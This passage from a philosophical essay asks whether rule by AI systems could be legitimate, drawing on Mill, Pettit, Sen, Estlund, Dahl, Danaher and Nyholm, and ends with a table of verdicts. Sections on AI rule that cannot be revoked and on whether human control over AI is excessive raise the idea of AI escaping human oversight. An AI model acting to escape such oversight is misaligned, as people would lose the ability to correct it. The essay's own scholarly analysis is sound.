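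In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011) rejects the service conception altogether. He argues that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for thinking they have authority. Suppose a man would retire richer if he followed all of his clever neighbour's instructions about money. He may be foolish to ignore her, but he hasn't wronged her, and she has no right to give him orders. A supporter of AI government could reply that people need only a good reason to follow the systems, whether or not they owe them obedience. That reply works for advice, but governments also fine and imprison people who don't comply, and the good sense of complying doesn't obviously justify punishing those who don't.

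### What people lose by not taking part

John Stuart Mill challenged the case for a perfect ruler in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a good despot could overcome the enormous difficulty of running a country alone. One man of "superhuman mental activity" would then manage the affairs of a "mentally passive people". He thought this passivity followed from the very idea of absolute power.

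Mill argued that few people think hard about something when their thoughts will have no effect, or prepare for a job that nobody will ever let them do. He thought people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it, and their interests shrink to their own comfort and amusement. He contrasted them with the citizens of ancient Athens, who sat on juries and in the assembly, and with Englishmen who served on juries or in parish offices. These duties made ordinary people weigh interests other than their own.

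The evidence for this empirical claim is mixed. The drop in adenoma detection among doctors after they started using AI fits it, but that study concerned a single professional skill. Most citizens of democracies do little in politics beyond voting, yet many put their energy into businesses, science, sport or raising children. People might therefore lose their capacity for politics, as Mill claims, without losing their energy in general. His claim would be more worrying if AI systems also did the business and the science, because people's effort in those fields would then make little difference either.

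Mill also claimed that an active, self-reliant character is better than a passive, contented one, partly because active people are the ones who improve things. That defence fails in a country where AI systems make all the improvements. It leaves the view that being an active person is better even if a passive one would be just as comfortable.

If the AI systems kept everyone as capable as Mill's Athenians by running realistic exercises in which people governed simulated towns, someone who shared his worry about character should be satisfied. Anyone who still objected would have to say that making real decisions together is valuable in itself, which is a different claim. Mill would probably have doubted that the exercises could work, because everyone would know that nothing depended on them. But people train for years to play chess even though nothing depends on the games.

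Mill also considered a despot who allowed a free press and let people run local affairs. Sooner or later, public opinion would turn against one of the despot's policies. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king and no longer a despot. If he didn't, he would have to suppress the opposition or live with permanent hostility. Government by an AI system that always gave way to settled public opinion would be closer to revocable delegation than to benevolent rule, whatever its constitution said. But people would have no remedy if the system stopped giving way.

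Mill's own record shows how a principle like this can fail. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and accepted despotism over peoples he considered unready for self-government, provided it prepared them for something better. An AI system could judge humanity unready in the same way, and if it also decided when people were ready, the preparation might never end.

### Dependence on a kind ruler

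Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power, would object even if everyone stayed active and capable. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, quotes Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. The dominating party doesn't have to interfere. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still a slave. In Pettit's image, freedom requires that all the doors be open and that there be no doorkeeper who could close one with little or no penalty.

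Pettit argues that people are free only if their preferences prevail without depending on anyone's goodwill. A defender of benevolent rule might answer that people are free if they get what they prefer, whatever it is. Pettit replies that someone whom the powerful treat badly could then make herself free by learning to like them, to flatter them, or to hide what she was doing. Most people would say that she had learned to cope with her lack of freedom. Irrevocable rule by benevolent AI systems fails Pettit's test even if the systems grant every wish.

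Amartya Sen, whose work Pettit was defending, agreed that this idea was important but didn't think it was the whole of freedom. He gave the example of a disabled woman who can't leave home without help. She might have no help, kind volunteers who always take her wherever she wants to go, or paid servants who have to obey her. For Pettit, she is free only when she has the servants, because the volunteers could stop coming. Sen thought this left out the large difference between being able to go out and being stuck at home. He wanted to keep both distinctions.

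Sen's reply is persuasive about the imaginary country. People whom the AI systems have cured of a crippling disease can do things they couldn't do before, so it would be odd to say that their freedom hasn't grown at all. But that freedom would be insecure if the systems could withdraw the treatment and nobody could object. Qizilbash argues in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that the two approaches are closer than this exchange suggests.

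Pettit and Sen may differ more over whether good results could ever justify undemocratic rule. In *A Question for Sen about Democracy and Justice*, Pettit observes that both of them consider democracy and socio-economic justice important enough that either could outweigh the other when comparing regimes. But he argues that a theory of justice should not recommend an undemocratic arrangement, because theorising about justice involves presuppositions that such a recommendation would undermine. One such presupposition might be that the audience is fit to judge the argument. Writers who urge the public to accept permanent AI rule are in an awkward position, because they treat readers as competent to make a major political decision while asking them to give up making any more.

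### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Pettit's objection assumes a master with a will, but an AI system may have no interests of its own. A flood can close a road without dominating the people who wanted to use it. If an AI system is more like a flood than a master, the people it governs might still be free, even if they are unlucky when it fails them.

If a company or a few officials can rewrite the system's instructions, everyone else is subject to their will, and the system's own lack of interests doesn't matter. If nobody can change the system, it may still count as an agent itself. Republican theorists commonly say that companies and states dominate people, although a company has no feelings or welfare of its own. On this view, something can dominate people if it makes choices and can impose them with impunity, and an AI system that governs a country meets both conditions.

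The claim that an AI system could not dominate anyone is strongest for a system whose aims are fixed so firmly that it can only serve people. Nobody would need to flatter it, so the argument about the flatterer would lose much of its force, and it could hardly be said to interfere "at will". But people would have to know that its aims were fixed and keep agreeing with them. A system committed forever to what people wanted in 2026 would resemble a constitution that nobody can amend, and those people's great-grandchildren would have no say in how they were governed, even though they had no master.

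Rost argues that the capability gap itself makes a superintelligent system a source of domination. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by restructuring oversight, narrowing mandates or replacing officials, but Rost thinks none of these removes the gap. Rost concludes that non-domination under a permanent gap needs new theory as well as better institutions.

The gap probably isn't enough on its own. Armies could overpower the civilians who command them, yet in stable democracies they obey, partly because an army consists of many people who might refuse to join a coup. A single AI system has no such people inside it. Several systems that checked one another might be a partial substitute, and Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need something like this. Republicans also face a difficulty if they treat every unchecked power as domination. The philosopher Thomas Simpson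 objected in 2017 that nobody would ever be free on that view, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together against anyone. Republicans therefore need to say how unlikely interference must be, or how much the interferer must stand to lose, before the power to interfere stops counting as domination. Defenders of an AI ruler could then argue that it meets that standard.

### Knowing best and being in charge

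The political philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others what to do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that authority follows from these two facts. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund applied the argument to giving economists extra votes. Even if the economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it. For Estlund, that possibility alone means nobody can expect all citizens to accept the economists' expertise as a justification for enforcing their decisions. He added in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can sometimes be legitimate, but "Because I know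 best" is not a sufficient explanation of why.

The argument applies just as well to an AI system that is right about everything. A religious community that thinks the system has the wrong idea of a good life, for example, could reasonably reject its rule. But someone can reasonably object to any form of government, including majority rule, so Estlund needs to show that objections to an AI ruler are more serious than objections to being outvoted. Unlike an AI ruler's subjects, a defeated voter can at least be told that the procedure gave nobody a special status.

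The philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours giving more power to well-informed voters, replied that his view doesn't depend on the fallacy. As *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports, Brennan takes the fallacy to be the belief that expertise is a sufficient reason to hold power over others. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power. A defendant can object to an ignorant jury without claiming that the cleverest person in court should decide the case. Applied to AI, this argument might justify removing human voters from power, but it wouldn't justify putting AI systems in their place. It also needs a standard of competence that doesn't rise with every new model, just as a good surgeon remains competent when a better one joins the hospital.

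People would also have to agree on which expert to obey. *Authority and Expertise* sets out an argument that, in a society with many different values, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has the general authority that governments claim. The same problem could arise with AI systems. If conservatives trusted one company's system and socialists trusted another's, each group might do better by following its own, but neither system would have authority over the whole country.

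Robert Dahl, who defined final control of the agenda, also wrote a long criticism of guardianship, the idea going back to Plato that a class of people with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. In the part that Rost summarises, Dahl argues that the knowledge and virtue guardians would need are practically impossible to attain, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that it has them. Superintelligent systems might have the knowledge, so this part of Dahl's case may rest on limits that apply only to humans.

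Other parts of Dahl's case are harder to rebut. He argued that governing well takes more than scientific knowledge, because most important policies trade one good thing against another. An AI system might correctly predict that a programme of constant surveillance would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but that wouldn't settle how much privacy a life is worth. If that question has no correct answer, the system can't be an expert on it. If it has one and the system can identify it, we still need to answer Estlund's question of what makes the system boss.

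None of this rules out a government that uses AI systems for nearly everything, as long as citizens keep final control.

### Public decisions that nobody can follow

*The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) adapts Estlund's argument to computers. "Algocracy" is government by algorithm, and John Danaher is concerned that officials, legislators and courts increasingly rely on systems that limit people's opportunities to participate. He sets aside privacy and data protection and asks whether such decisions can be legitimate. The threat is that if an algorithm reaches better decisions by methods people can't follow, there will be constant pressure to use it, and citizens will be less and less able to understand or challenge what their government does.

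Danaher examines two responses. "Resistance" means keeping such systems out of public decisions, which would give up their benefits. "Accommodation" means helping people keep up, perhaps through human enhancement. He doubts that either would succeed without risking other things people value about making decisions together.

Rost distinguishes opaque decisions from incomprehensible ones. A decision is opaque if people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible if they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. This distinction offers an answer to sceptics, who could object that citizens have never followed most public decisions. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, for example. But a diligent reader could understand even a judge's 200-page opinion. This matters even to people who will never read it, because journalists,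 opposition politicians and rival lawyers can read it for them, which nobody could do with an incomprehensible decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, even though its developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and ruled that judges could consider the score but not let it determine the sentence. As Rost points out, that compromise relies on judges still being able to reach their own judgement. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers, so judges lost little accuracy by keeping the decision, but they would lose far more if the program were nearly always right.

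Rost adds that several safeguards weaken at once when people can't understand an AI system. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Three independent safeguards that each miss 20% of bad decisions will all miss the same one only 0.8% of the time, but if all three depend on understanding the system, and so fail together, they will miss 20%.

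Danaher's later *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that algorithmic government can both emancipate and enslave people. A system that explained a benefits decision in plain words and drafted the appeal would leave a claimant better able to challenge her government than most people are now. But explanation can't do much about Danaher's original threat, which comes from systems that make better decisions only by reasoning in ways people can't follow.

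### Whether people should have control over AI

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) asks whether it is always good for people to have control. He observes that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell seem to assume that people should have as much control over AI as possible. Elsewhere in life, some kinds of control are ethically problematic, above all control over other people. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good and when there is something wrong with wanting it.

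The problem would be most serious if AI systems had moral standing, meaning that what happened to them mattered for their own sake. Pettit's test could then also apply to people's power over AI systems. Trustees who could rewrite or delete the fund's AI system at will would dominate it, even if they were kind. People might have to dominate AI systems to avoid being dominated by them.

But it isn't always wrong to have considerable control over another being. Parents control small children, and courts can take away a dangerous driver's licence. It also matters what the control covers. Shareholders who can dismiss a manager have power only over her job, and nobody thinks they wrong her merely by having it. The trustees could likewise end the AI system's authority over the fund without deleting the system. So even if AI systems had moral standing, that would be a reason to limit what people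 may do to them, but not to let them govern for ever.

If there were many AI systems and they had interests in how the country was run, supporters of democracy might have to ask whether the systems should vote. Because the systems could easily be copied, they could soon outnumber human voters. A country that wanted to keep humans in control without facing that question could try to avoid building systems likely to have moral standing, but no one knows how to tell which systems those would be.

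### Verdicts on the three arrangements

The table applies each account to the imaginary country, assuming the AI systems decide well. Most of these writers didn't consider these exact arrangements, so the verdicts are interpretations.

| Account | Revocable delegation | Irrevocable benevolent rule | Permanent public rule that leaves private life alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Legitimate where people act better on their own reasons by following the systems | Illegitimate in personal matters, and doubtful elsewhere if people can't check that it serves them | Probably legitimate, if people can know that it serves them |
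| Mill | Acceptable if people still take a real part in public affairs | Bad, because it makes people passive | Bad, because people's interests shrink to private comfort |
| Pettit | Compatible with freedom if people can really use their power to revoke it | Domination, however kind the systems are | Domination, because the systems could start interfering in private life whenever they chose |
| Sen | Good for freedom if it widens what people can do | People can do more, but their freedom is insecure | The same, with more room for personal choice |
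| Estlund | Legitimate if the authority comes from a procedure that reasonable citizens can accept | Illegitimate if its only basis is that the systems know best | Illegitimate on the same ground, for public matters |
| Dahl | Acceptable while citizens keep final control | Guardianship | Guardianship over everything public |
| Danaher | A threat to legitimacy if citizens can't follow the decisions | The same threat, with no way to resist it later | The same threat, confined to public decisions |
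| Nyholm | Open to question if the systems have moral standing and people's control over them is complete | No problem of excessive human control | No problem of excessive human control |
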